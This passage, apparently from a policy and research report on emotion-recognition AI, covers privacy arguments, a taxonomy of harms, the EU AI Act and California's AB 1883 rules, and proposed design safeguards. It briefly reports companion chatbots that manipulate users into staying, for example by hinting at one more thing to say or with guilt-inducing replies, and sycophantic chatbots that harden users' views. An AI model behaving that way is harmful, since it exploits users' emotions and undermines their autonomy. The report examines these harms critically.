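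The upgrade looks much better if the dashboard detects exhaustion and the only consequence is that workers are offered a rest break. More of the people who are tired get a break, fewer people get a pointless message, and the main remaining drawback is that the employer knows who is exhausted. The permitted uses of a label can therefore matter as much as its error rate.

### Emotional privacy

In the Leiden thesis *Emotional privacy*, Alexandra Prégent asks what would be wrong with a system that worked perfectly. In one scenario, Marie, a senior surgeon in a bitter custody dispute, arrives at work looking calm and glad to concentrate on her patients. The hospital's monitor detects her distress and displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of her colleagues. It then blocks her from signing orders before operations and prompts her to attend a wellbeing debrief.

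A monitor could correctly detect Marie's distress and still wrongly predict how well she would operate. If it were right about both, her patients would have a strong interest in the result. Prégent accepts that safety can sometimes outweigh emotional privacy, but would require the hospital to show that a less exposing method, such as a confidential check, would not work.

Prégent defines emotional privacy as the ability to manage how easily others can read one's feelings. If a colleague notices that Marie looks tense, Marie has lost a little privacy, but she can still explain, change the subject or smile. Prégent considers such losses a normal part of social life. A violation occurs when a person can no longer influence what others learn, because the system detects the feeling whatever they do with their face and voice. Marie can then no longer present herself as she wishes or keep her divorce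 separate from her job.

Accurate emotion readings can also harm people other than the person being read. *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (Prégent, 2026) gives the example of someone who apologises while still feeling irritated. The apology can be sincere, because it commits the person to behaving better, and it can begin to repair a friendship before the irritation fades. If a device shows the listener that the person is irritated, the apology may fail. A teacher who hides frustration from a struggling student, or a parent who hides fear from a sick child, also relies on being able to show something other than what they feel.

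One objection is that people would adapt, perhaps by learning not to take a flash of irritation seriously. Prégent replies that new customs could not replace what was lost, because people would no longer be able to take responsibility for a stance before their feelings matched it. This argument is philosophical, but researchers could test part of it by showing some listeners a readout of an apologiser's feelings, then measuring whether they forgave less and whether the effect wore off with practice.

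Another objection is that people already read one another's faces all the time. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has argued that if it is acceptable to watch the street from a window, privacy theorists have not shown why a security camera violates anyone's privacy. Prégent expects the same challenge to emotion inference, and answers that human readings are tentative and open to correction, while a perfect system's would be constant and one-sided. Many small improvements can also turn one practice into another, as when mobile phones became computers that also make calls. But Prégent assumes that a perfect system has already become a different practice, which doesn't help a regulator decide how accurate or widespread a real system must be before it counts as a new kind of threat.

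Emotional privacy may also depend less on accuracy than on whether people believe the system. If Marie's colleagues trusted the monitor, a false alarm would also have made them doubt her composure. *When machines misread our feelings* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2025) treats misreading itself as a threat to privacy. Uguz (2025) argues in *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* that the possibility of detection can pressure people into changing how they act. Both points count against Prégent's proposition that the ethical risks come mainly from future accuracy rather than present errors. Prégent has a stronger case in warning against laws justified only by the systems' inaccuracy, since that justification would weaken with every improvement.

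The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, gives another reason why a correct inference can be wrong to share. Under this theory, information should flow in ways that suit the setting. Each setting has norms about whose information is shared, what kind it is, who sends and receives it, and on what terms, such as in confidence. Marie's counsellor can properly learn of her distress, but a screen on the surgical floor shows it to different people on different terms. A new flow that breaks the existing norms counts as a likely violation, though it may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one did.

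Prégent objects that this test can fail once a practice has become normal. If the hospital has written the monitor into its safety rules, the flow of information matches the official norms, and the test may never flag it. Prégent would keep Nissenbaum's method but add emotional privacy to what the moral assessment must protect. This would matter most in workplaces that have analysed voices for years, where staff and managers may no longer find the practice unusual.

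### The harms in "Affective AI Safety"

*Affective AI Safety* covers a wider set of harms, including those from recommendation systems and chatbots that never name an emotion. Ifländer and colleagues define its subject as risks that would not exist, or would be fundamentally different, if humans had no emotions. They sort the harms by the system's role (detecting emotions, provoking them or holding a conversation), by who suffers, and by whether the harm comes from a single reply or builds over time.

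In affective self-alienation, a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect a system's influence instead of their own values and history. For example, someone who spends months with a feed that rewards outrage may stop noticing things they used to care about.

One fairness harm is what the philosopher Arina Pismenny and colleagues call emotional injustice. Ifländer and colleagues explain it as a pattern of misreading that makes a group's feelings seem illegitimate. If software keeps misreading Black people's frustration as aggression, they may learn to hide the frustration, or even try not to feel it.

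Relational harms occur when a system replaces human relationships or makes them harder to sustain. A person who gets used to a companion app that never disagrees may lose patience with friends who do. That would also hurt the friends, even though they never used the app.

Greater accuracy would reduce emotional injustice if it extended to the groups these systems misread. It would not prevent the other two types of harm, and could make them worse. For example, a companion app that inferred its user's emotions perfectly might displace the user's friends faster than a less accurate one.

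Ifländer and colleagues also claim that misclassification denies a person's experience, even if it has no other consequences. A system may label someone who feels grief mixed with relief as simply "sad" and respond only to that label. They call this "a sort of emotional gaslighting". The phrase overstates the harm when the wrong label sits in a database that the person never sees. It fits better when a chatbot insists that users are angry after they have said they are not, or when an employer believes the software over the employee.

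The paper is mainly a conceptual argument and reports no new measurements. Its most direct evidence is for relational harms. It cites research in which flattering chatbots made users more certain they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts with others, and experiments in which users of a companion app felt closer to it than to their best human friend. Its case for self-alienation relies largely on an analogy with adaptive preferences, in which people with few options come to want only what they can get.

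Self-alienation is also hard to test, because Ifländer and colleagues expect the altered feelings to seem authentic to the person who has them. Friends, novels and therapy also change people's feelings, and the researchers give no practical way to tell when a change has stopped being the person's own. They do call for tests that follow whole conversations and for measures of dependency and lost autonomy. For now, their taxonomy is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating how much harm is occurring.

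### Ban it, restrict it or regulate it?

*What should we do with Emotion AI?* (Andalibi, Stark and colleagues, 2024) asks whether society should regulate, ban, promote or re-imagine the technology. The group that wrote it includes both Picard and critics of emotion AI. Others have already taken a position.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research centre in Washington, wants the technology banned in all contexts. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), addressed to the Dutch data protection authority, argues both that emotion inference does not work and that it would harm privacy and autonomy even if it did. The Center for AI and Digital Policy has also recommended an outright ban, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a study of American policy.

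Other proposals depend on the setting. The same study reports that the Brookings Institution, a think tank, recommended a federal ban on the technology in law enforcement but not elsewhere, where it might make valuable contributions. The EU's ban covers workplaces and schools. Prégent would keep emotion data out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements of sincerity, but sees a possible use in dementia care, where a system could detect pain or fear in residents who can no longer describe it.

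Many researchers in affective computing prefer regulated use. *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR via Fusion of Facial Images* (2026) presents a system for virtual reality headsets with possible uses in therapy and communication training. It recommends risk assessments, continuous monitoring, and tools that ask for consent in advance and show users when a device is recording sensitive data. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) warns against collecting or sharing emotional data without permission, and advises people to use the technology as an aid, not as a substitute for human relationships. Regulated use is much easier to defend for a patient who wants the help and can take off the headset than for an employee being watched by a camera.

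These positions differ partly over whether the science is valid. EPIC thinks it is probably impossible to identify emotions from outward signs. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has defended some of the work as "emerging experimental". EPIC relies heavily on the review by Barrett and colleagues, which found that faces are weak evidence of emotion but not worthless. EPIC is more convincing about individual products, such as an "aggression detector" for American schools that its makers had trained in a Dutch pub district. Coughing and cheering set it off. Such evidence can justify banning a product or a use, but it can't show that every future system will fail. A permanent general ban therefore has to rest on EPIC's other argument, about privacy and autonomy.

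Consent is another difference between them. EPIC points out that a classroom system analyses every student, and that a student who objects may have no other school to go to. Workers face the same problem, and one of the call centre workers described earlier left after refusing to sign. Regulated use is therefore most plausible where people can refuse without losing anything important. Even then, Prégent thinks consent can cover a particular disclosure but not a general loss of control over how readable one's emotions are. Marie might agree to be monitored as a surgeon, but the monitor cannot separate her feelings about surgery from her feelings about her divorce.

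Prégent suggests that consent might be enough in some cases, and gives the example of a voluntary emotion check at an airport in return for faster screening. The example works only because the imagined system makes no mistakes. At a real border, most of the people flagged would be honest, as in the earlier lie-detector example. Travellers in a hurry also may not feel free to refuse.

The last disagreement is over whether permitted uses will stay separate from forbidden ones. EPIC warns of "mission creep" and cites schools that monitored students' web searches to prevent self-harm but revealed some students' sexual orientation to their parents. That software did not infer emotions, but a camera that monitors truck drivers for fatigue carries a similar risk. One response is the duty of loyalty that *A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* (2025) proposes. Such a duty generally forbids a company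 from using people's data against their interests, even if they agreed to it.

Design can separate some helpful uses from harmful ones. In another of Prégent's scenarios, Alfred wears a device to manage his stress, and two guests at a dinner see his phone display an "arousal spike" notification as a friend's spouse speaks. Prégent suggests removing such notifications, so that Alfred sees his data only when he opens the app. That would protect him at dinner, but it would not stop people from pointing their own devices at others. In a third scenario, viewers do this with their phones, which score a minister's public apology at 10% for remorse. Removing notifications also offers little protection when an employer controls both the device and the data. In that case, banning the software from the workplace is easier to enforce than limiting the purposes it can be used for, because an inspector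 can check whether it is installed more easily than why a manager looked at a score.

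## What does the law forbid and allow?

The European Union and California have both banned most uses of emotion inference by employers on their staff, but much other emotion inference remains legal. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, is the more detailed of the two laws. Its rules for a system depend on the data the system uses, the setting, and in some cases the harm it does.

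| Provision of the AI Act | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | Bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Bans harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(3) | Requires organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them | 2 August 2026 |
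| Annex III, point 1(c) | Makes emotion recognition that the Act does not ban "high-risk" | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide to the bans. It works through many examples, but it is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

### Which systems the Act covers

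The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

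Behavioural characteristics include gait, eye movements and typing rhythm, so the definition covers software that infers stress from how someone types, but not from the words themselves.

The European Commission also distinguishes expressions from emotions. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera, because a smile is only a visible movement. Concluding from those smiles that a presenter is happy is emotion recognition. The distinction fits the science, but it gives workers limited protection, since an employer can still count smiles and demand more smiling.

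The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, so a camera that only checks whether a driver is falling asleep is not an emotion recognition system. But a company can't avoid the definition by calling an emotion an attitude. If its software finds that an employee has an "angry attitude", the Commission treats that as an emotion.

The Act applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it. MorphCast, the meeting-analysis company that moved to California, is therefore still subject to the ban if European employers use its results. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, and it puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The viewers in Prégent's scenario who score a minister's apology with their phones would not violate it, although the app's supplier could have duties of its own.

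### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act gives two reasons for the ban. One is that workers and students have much less power than the organisations that would monitor them. The other is scientific doubt about the systems, including their "limited reliability" and "lack of specificity", two measures that Barrett and colleagues also used in their 2019 review of facial expressions. The imbalance of power would remain a reason for the ban even if the systems improved, which answers part of Prégent's worry about laws of this kind.

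"Workplace" has a broad meaning. It includes shops, cars and online meetings, and it protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. The European Commission gives these examples:

- A call centre may not track its agents' anger through webcams or voice analysis, but it may track callers' anger, for instance to help agents cope.
- A supermarket may not use cameras to check whether its staff are happy. Article 5(1)(f) does not stop it from using them to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it does not track employees.
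- An employer may not analyse faces and voices in video meetings to monitor a team's emotional tone, even if the aim is to prevent conflict.
- A school or university may not infer students' interest or attention. It may track their eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, unless the software also infers anxiety.

The classroom cameras in Hangzhou would probably be illegal in the EU for this reason. A language-learning app that reads emotions is legal if someone chooses to use it at home, but not if a school requires it.

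The Commission allows employers to use emotion recognition to train staff, which the Act does not mention, if the results cannot affect the person's job and nobody responsible for personnel decisions sees them. MetLife and Humana use voice software to prompt call-centre agents, but Humana's supervisors reportedly receive reports from it, which would rule out the exemption there.

### The medical and safety exceptions

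The Commission wants regulators to read both exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers treatment with devices that carry a CE mark (a declaration that a product meets EU requirements) and tools that help autistic, blind or deaf people. It does not cover general wellbeing, so an employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression. The earlier example of searching 10,000 staff for people in distress would therefore be illegal if the software used faces or voices. Losing such searches matters less than it might seem, because they produce many false alarms and there is little evidence that they help.

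The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. For example, an employer may measure stress in someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the readings to judge that person's performance. The employer must also show that the monitoring is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work.

Marie, the surgeon in Prégent's scenario, is a harder case, because her hospital could argue that it was protecting patients' lives. The hospital would have to explain why a confidential check would not be enough, which is close to the test Prégent proposes. Even if its argument succeeded, the hospital could not reuse the readings to manage her wellbeing.

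### Where the ban is unclear

The Commission interprets the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only inferences from biometric data, partly to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act, but the article's text does not mention biometric data. If the Court of Justice rejected that interpretation, scoring employees' messages for resentment could also be illegal.

For now, employers can analyse people's words under the Commission's reading of the ban, although words usually reveal more than a face, voice or pulse. A call centre might transcribe its agents' calls and analyse only the transcripts, which seems to fall outside the ban although the words were spoken. One defence of this limit is that a camera monitors people even when they are silent, while people at least choose to write a message. A ban on all text analysis might also cover ordinary writing tools that warn that an email sounds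 rude.

The ban could also be narrower than the Commission thinks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a think tank analysis, points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data as only data that can identify a specific person. The Commission applies the AI Act's broader definition, but a recital (an explanatory note) in the Act says the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If the GDPR's definition applied, many systems that read faces but can't identify anyone would fall outside the ban.

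It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions, because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes them but the ban refers only to emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face in meetings and predicts that they plan to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority think the ban covers intentions.

The law is also unclear about tools that infer emotions as a side function, such as a meeting transcription tool that can also report moods. General AI models make this question more pressing because they can infer feelings from a voice or a video without being built for it. An employer who asked such a model how an employee felt in a recorded meeting would probably be breaking the ban. It is much less certain that the model's developer would be, because the developer did not supply it for that purpose.

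The distinction between a physical state and an emotion is hard to apply in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that signs of pain or fatigue can look like emotion, and that the Act does not explain whether a mood counts as an emotion. A company could sell a "fatigue" monitor that often flags sad people.

### Manipulation and vulnerable people

The Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation do not depend on biometric data, so they also apply to text-only chatbots, although both bans are hard to violate.

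Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested show how much those conditions exclude. The most effective tactic, hinting that there was one more thing to say, is arguably manipulative, but the delay it caused, about 80 seconds, is not significant harm. A regulator would have to prove that such delays add up to serious harm over months, and there is little research on that. The word "purposefully" could also make the ban harder to apply. The ban covers effects as well as aims, but a company whose chatbot learned guilt-inducing replies in training could argue that nobody chose the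 technique.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only if the system distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, grief or heartbreak, so an app that infers that an adult has just been through a break-up and offers her a discount at midnight is unlikely to break this rule. An app that offered an expensive loan to someone deep in debt, on the evening it inferred that they were panicking, would come much closer to breaking it. So would a platform that helped advertisers target teenagers when they felt worthless.

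China's 2026 measures on humanlike AI services, such as companion chatbots, grew out of a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published in December 2025. The draft banned using emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. It also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction.

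Such a duty requires companies to infer users' emotions to prevent emotional harm. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' study often failed users in crisis, and the duty could help some of these users. But it also obliges companies to collect the information that a manipulative service would use. And because few users are in crisis at any moment, many interventions would be false alarms.

### Customers, travellers and the public

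Outside work and education, the Act mostly permits emotion recognition but attaches duties to it. Shops may analyse customers' faces, and advertisers may use "intelligent billboards" that respond to them, as long as they comply with other laws and the bans on manipulation and exploitation. Police may also use emotion recognition.

Article 50(3) requires any organisation that uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's stated reason is that organisations increasingly use emotion recognition on people without their knowledge.

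McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says an organisation can meet the duty with a written notice, an icon or a spoken announcement, as long as people can easily notice and understand it. According to the briefing, the duty covers later analysis of recordings as well as live monitoring, but does not apply where the law authorises a system to detect or investigate crimes. It puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says the systems covered include a wearable that infers its user's mood and a game that captures players' expressions.

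A notice makes monitoring less covert, but it doesn't give people a way to refuse. A shopper who sees a sign at the door can go elsewhere, but a traveller may have only one railway station in town. A notice may not protect people from influence either, judging by the small experiment in which Wei and colleagues told people about a chatbot's heart-rate sensing. The duty to give notice applies only to biometric systems, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that adapts to a user's mood from their writing alone, although the chatbot's provider must make clear that the user is talking to AI.

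Companies that build high-risk systems have heavier duties. They must manage the systems' risks, check the training data, keep records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply to emotion recognition from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers said that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

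The delay may have a lasting effect, because the duties will apply to a system already on the market by December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A company that releases an emotion-reading camera before the deadline could keep selling an unchanged version without meeting the duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

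According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines class even consumer smartwatch software as high-risk if it uses heart rate to detect feelings. That seems strict for a device people wear by choice, but less so if an insurer or employer can see the readings.

### What the Act does about biased readings

Builders of high-risk systems must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and correct them. To find out whether a system misreads Black people as angry, they may need to know which people in their test data are Black, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such information. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lets them use it if no other data would be adequate, provided that, among other conditions, they strictly limit access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems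 and to builders of other AI, but it does not require them to test for bias.

The Act also limits one proposed remedy for cultural bias, tailoring readings to a person's background. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's traits, such as race or religion. Software that guessed someone's race from their face to adjust its emotion labels would probably break this rule. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) treats inferring ethnic origin as high-risk rather than banned, but race and ethnic origin may be hard to separate in a system that uses a camera. Asking users to describe their own background, as Turdubaeva and Lee suggest, avoids the problem.

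### Data protection law

The GDPR applies to any personal data, including written messages, so it covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. It does not ban emotion inference, but an organisation needs a legal basis for using people's data and must follow principles such as fairness and openness.

Hungary's data protection authority applied the GDPR to Budapest Bank in 2022, three years before the AI Act's ban took effect. The bank had used AI to infer the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles, fined it and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority also held that the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately, because they were in a subordinate position.

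The authority treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data, without classifying them as biometric, so its reasoning could extend to an employer that scores staff messages. The case also concerned callers, whose emotions the AI Act lets companies infer, so a system can comply with the Act and still be illegal. But the GDPR requires a judgement about each case, and another company with a stronger reason or better safeguards might win. This makes the GDPR harder for a worker to rely on than a ban.

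EPIC had addressed its call for a general ban to the Dutch data protection authority. In a July 2025 report, the authority warned that emotion recognition rests on disputed assumptions and that people can't always tell when a customer service line or a wearable is reading their feelings. The notice duty that took effect a year later addresses the second problem. The authority interprets the workplace ban as covering home working, online learning and recruitment.

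The EU's directive on platform work gives stronger protection to people who work for companies such as food delivery apps. From December 2026, it bars these companies from using automated systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban is not limited to biometric data, so it covers a courier's messages as well as their voice. The directive takes effect through national laws, which may not all be ready on time.

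### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", according to the final text reproduced by the legislative tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 1883*, 2026).

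The law also bans collecting neural data, meaning measurements of brain or nerve activity. Brain signals from a headset would count. Heart-rate readings from a chair probably would not, but using them to infer nervousness would break the first ban.

It covers private companies and public bodies, including cities, school districts and the University of California. It has a narrow exemption for aircraft development and for defence, security and space work where federal rules or contracts make the monitoring reasonably necessary. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The text sets no start date, which makes the date 1 January 2027.

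Unlike the EU ban, AB 1883 appears to cover emotion inference from text. It defines a surveillance tool as one that collects employees' "communications", among other things, and it doesn't limit emotion inference to biometric data. An earlier version did, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. It defined emotion recognition as the analysis of a worker's "biometric data and physical state". Since that limit is gone, a court would have little reason to apply it anyway.

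A product that reports only the average mood of a department is harder to classify, because the ban refers to an individual's emotional state. Delta, for example, uses software whose maker said its analytics did not name individuals. An employer could argue that it never learns what any one person feels. A worker could answer that the software has to analyze each person's messages before it can calculate an average.

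The California law is narrower in other respects. It protects current employees, so it probably does not cover job applicants, who are among those with the most to lose from a false reading. It doesn't protect students either, although it would protect teachers like the one Roemmich and colleagues interviewed.

The safety exception is also looser than the EU's. Employers may use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", but the law does not define safety, require them to try less intrusive methods first, or forbid them to reuse the data. An employer might claim that it monitors anger to prevent violence. A court should be sceptical of that claim because the evidence for such monitoring is weak, but the law does not require it to be.

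An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the law does not define a violation. If a call centre analysed the voices of 200 agents and each agent counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $100,000, which a large company could treat as a cost of doing business. If each call counted and every agent took 50 calls a day, the maximum would be $5 million a day. Courts can also order an employer to stop, and can award punitive damages and legal fees.

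Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors clearly have the power to enforce the law. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, state Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue. However, the final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, so it is arguable that they can still sue.

### Four systems compared

The table shows how both laws apply to four systems described earlier. It leaves out other laws, such as the GDPR, which applies to all four in the EU.

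| System | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice analysis of call-centre staff | Banned if it infers emotions, except for medical or safety reasons or for training that cannot affect the person's job | Banned if it infers emotions, except to ensure safety |
| Voice analysis of callers | Allowed, but the company must tell callers; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Not covered, because callers are not employees |
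| Text analysis of staff chat | Allowed, on the Commission's reading | Probably banned if it infers how individuals feel |
| Driver-fatigue camera | Allowed, because fatigue is not an emotion | Allowed, because fatigue is probably not an emotional state and the camera is for safety |

The laws differ most over staff chat. A company could score messages from its staff in Germany for anger, subject to the GDPR, but not messages from its staff in California.

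Both laws are hard to apply to call-centre software because a call has two speakers. A company that analyses only the caller's voice still learns something about the agent, since a caller who grows angrier may be reacting to what the agent said. If managers rank agents by how angry their callers become, the agents are under much the same pressure as they would be if the software inferred their own emotions.

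The fatigue camera is legal only while it is used to measure fatigue. A haulage company that used the same recordings to work out which drivers were resentful would break both laws.

### Too narrow or too burdensome?

European data protection regulators wanted a much wider ban. Their joint opinion on the AI Act, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, called using AI to infer people's emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended prohibiting it except for specific uses such as health and research.

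The Act's reasoning gives this objection some force. If unequal power justifies protecting workers and students, it seems to justify protecting asylum seekers, prisoners and people under police questioning too, since they have even less chance to refuse. Yet the law protects them less than it protects workers or students. Police are also exempt from the notice duty where the law authorises their system. The case for extending the ban to shops is weaker, since most customers can leave.

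In California, labour groups also want more regulation. According to summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), the earliest versions of the bill would also have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' religion or disability, and would have restricted facial recognition. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, praised the new laws but said unions must keep pushing for regulation.

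Employers' groups object to the burden of AB 1883. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) describes the bill as severely restraining productivity monitoring and tools that control access to worksites. That description fits the early versions better than the final one, which restricts such tools only if they infer emotions or collect neural data. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg likewise concludes in *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance of employees* that the bill targets a narrow group of tools.

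The complaint about regulatory burden is stronger in the EU. Before a company knows whether its product is legal there, it may have to decide whether the product detects a mood, an emotion or a physical state, and which definition of biometric data applies. Large companies can best afford legal advice on these questions. Delaying the high-risk duties gives everyone more time, but it doesn't resolve the questions, because the ban has applied since February 2025.

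Both laws are hard to enforce because enforcement often depends on someone noticing the monitoring, and most of the workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed could not tell whether it was happening. AB 1883 does not require employers to tell staff what their software infers, so a worker in California may have no reason to complain to the Labor Commissioner. An EU employer that breaks the ban is also unlikely to disclose it. Regulators would have to inspect workplaces or question the companies that sell the software, whose advertising is at least public.

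## Which safeguards and tests have been proposed, and do they work?

Bans on emotion inference are hard to enforce when nobody notices the monitoring, so a lot depends on how companies design their systems and what they are willing to sell. Researchers and companies have proposed many safeguards, but few have been tried on emotion inference itself, and none addresses all four risks.

### Declining to name an emotion

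Abstention is meant to reduce how often a system infers more than the evidence supports. A builder sets a confidence threshold, such as 80%, and the system names an emotion only when its confidence is higher. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if the system is more confident when it is right.

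That condition is doubtful for emotion, since the models that Inoshita and colleagues tested were almost as consistent on ambiguous comments as on clear ones. Models also abstain badly on other tasks. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), which tests spatial questions about images, no model scored above 55% on both the precision and the recall of its abstentions. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks about videos with missing information, suggests that models abstain less when there are few possible answers and when the question sounds like a request for a fact. A question such as "Which of these six emotions does she feel?" has both features.

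However, there is some evidence that instructions can make a model more careful. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's decisions to abstain depended on both its own confidence and the threshold in its instructions. The model was somewhat too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 53.5%, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%. A threshold for inferring emotion is only useful, though, if the model's confidence reflects what the writer felt.

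Abstention can also introduce bias. For example, the models that Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested abstained most often for Black people. And abstention doesn't protect someone whose hidden feeling a system infers correctly and with high confidence.

### Reporting several readings

A system can list the plausible readings instead of abstaining, which helps against both over-inference and cultural bias. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives the example of someone who wrote that they had put together a funeral service for their aunt. Most readers inferred sadness, but the writer had felt proud. A chatbot that mentioned both emotions would have included the correct one.

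One way to get a range is to ask a model the same question many times and report the spread of its answers. Inoshita and colleagues found that this works better when the answers are more random. Raising the randomness from its lowest to its highest setting reduced Qwen3-8B's divergence from human readers from 0.55 to 0.45 but barely changed GPT-5.4-mini's. RoBERTa, the small model trained on readers' labels, matched the readers far more closely, with a divergence of 0.10 on comments where all the readers agreed.

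Even a system that perfectly reproduced readers' opinions would have given most of the weight to sadness in the funeral example. A list of possible emotions is therefore more useful as a reason to ask the person what they feel than as a measurement. The list also offers no protection if the next piece of software keeps only the most likely emotion and uses it to flag the person.

### Seeing and correcting the result

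Letting people see what a system has inferred about them makes monitoring less covert, and letting them correct it gives them a way to object when the system misreads them. Each correction is also a label from the person themselves, which is better evidence than the inferred label it replaces.

When a person and the software disagree about what the person feels, others may believe the software. Even the experts consulted by Shu and colleagues slightly preferred GPT-4o's reading of the author's emotions to the author's own. A manager could easily do the same, so a correction needs to replace the inference in the file rather than be stored beside it.

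Correcting an inference can also mean disclosing something private, as the pregnant healthcare worker felt forced to do. A right to delete an inference without giving a reason would have served her better. Corrections take effort too, and in the earlier search for distress among 10,000 staff, 980 people would have had to contest a false flag.

### Local processing and deletion

A phone or laptop can infer an emotion without sending the recording anywhere, as Luo and colleagues' MindMirror tool was designed to do. This prevents a company from building an archive to search later for other purposes, and it makes leaks less likely. But an app can still act on the inference locally. For example, a shopping app could infer that a user is lonely and choose a midnight discount accordingly, without its maker receiving the emotion label. Local processing protects people even less on a work laptop,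 because the employer controls the machine.

Deleting recordings has a similar limit. The company that worked on the British railway trial said its system had stored no images, but the system had still estimated passengers' emotions. If a score or decision remains after the video is deleted, an error can be harder to contest because the evidence is gone.

Some anonymisation tools disguise a person's identity but deliberately preserve the emotion in their speech or writing. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) describes a contest whose 2024 edition required entrants to do this with speech, partly so that call centres could use outside companies to analyse it. The text tool in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) is likewise instructed to preserve emotion while hiding details such as age and education. These tools protect a caller whom nobody can identify from other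 records, but they offer much less protection to a call-centre agent whose employer knows who took each call.

### Limiting the purpose

Some systems have a purpose limit built in. *Variational Encoder--Multi-Decoder (VE-MD) for Privacy-by-functional-design (Group) Emotion Recognition* (2026) presents a system that outputs only a group's emotion, without identifying, tracking or scoring anyone in it. This is a stronger limit than encryption, which can hide the video while the system still labels each person.

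Group results can still expose individuals in small groups. Suppose a system rates the average stress of five people in a meeting at 4 out of 10, and the average falls to 3 when one of them leaves. If the other four people's scores have not changed, the person who left had a score of 8 (5 × 4 − 4 × 3). A system could prevent this by reporting only on large groups and at fixed times, but it would then be less useful to a manager.

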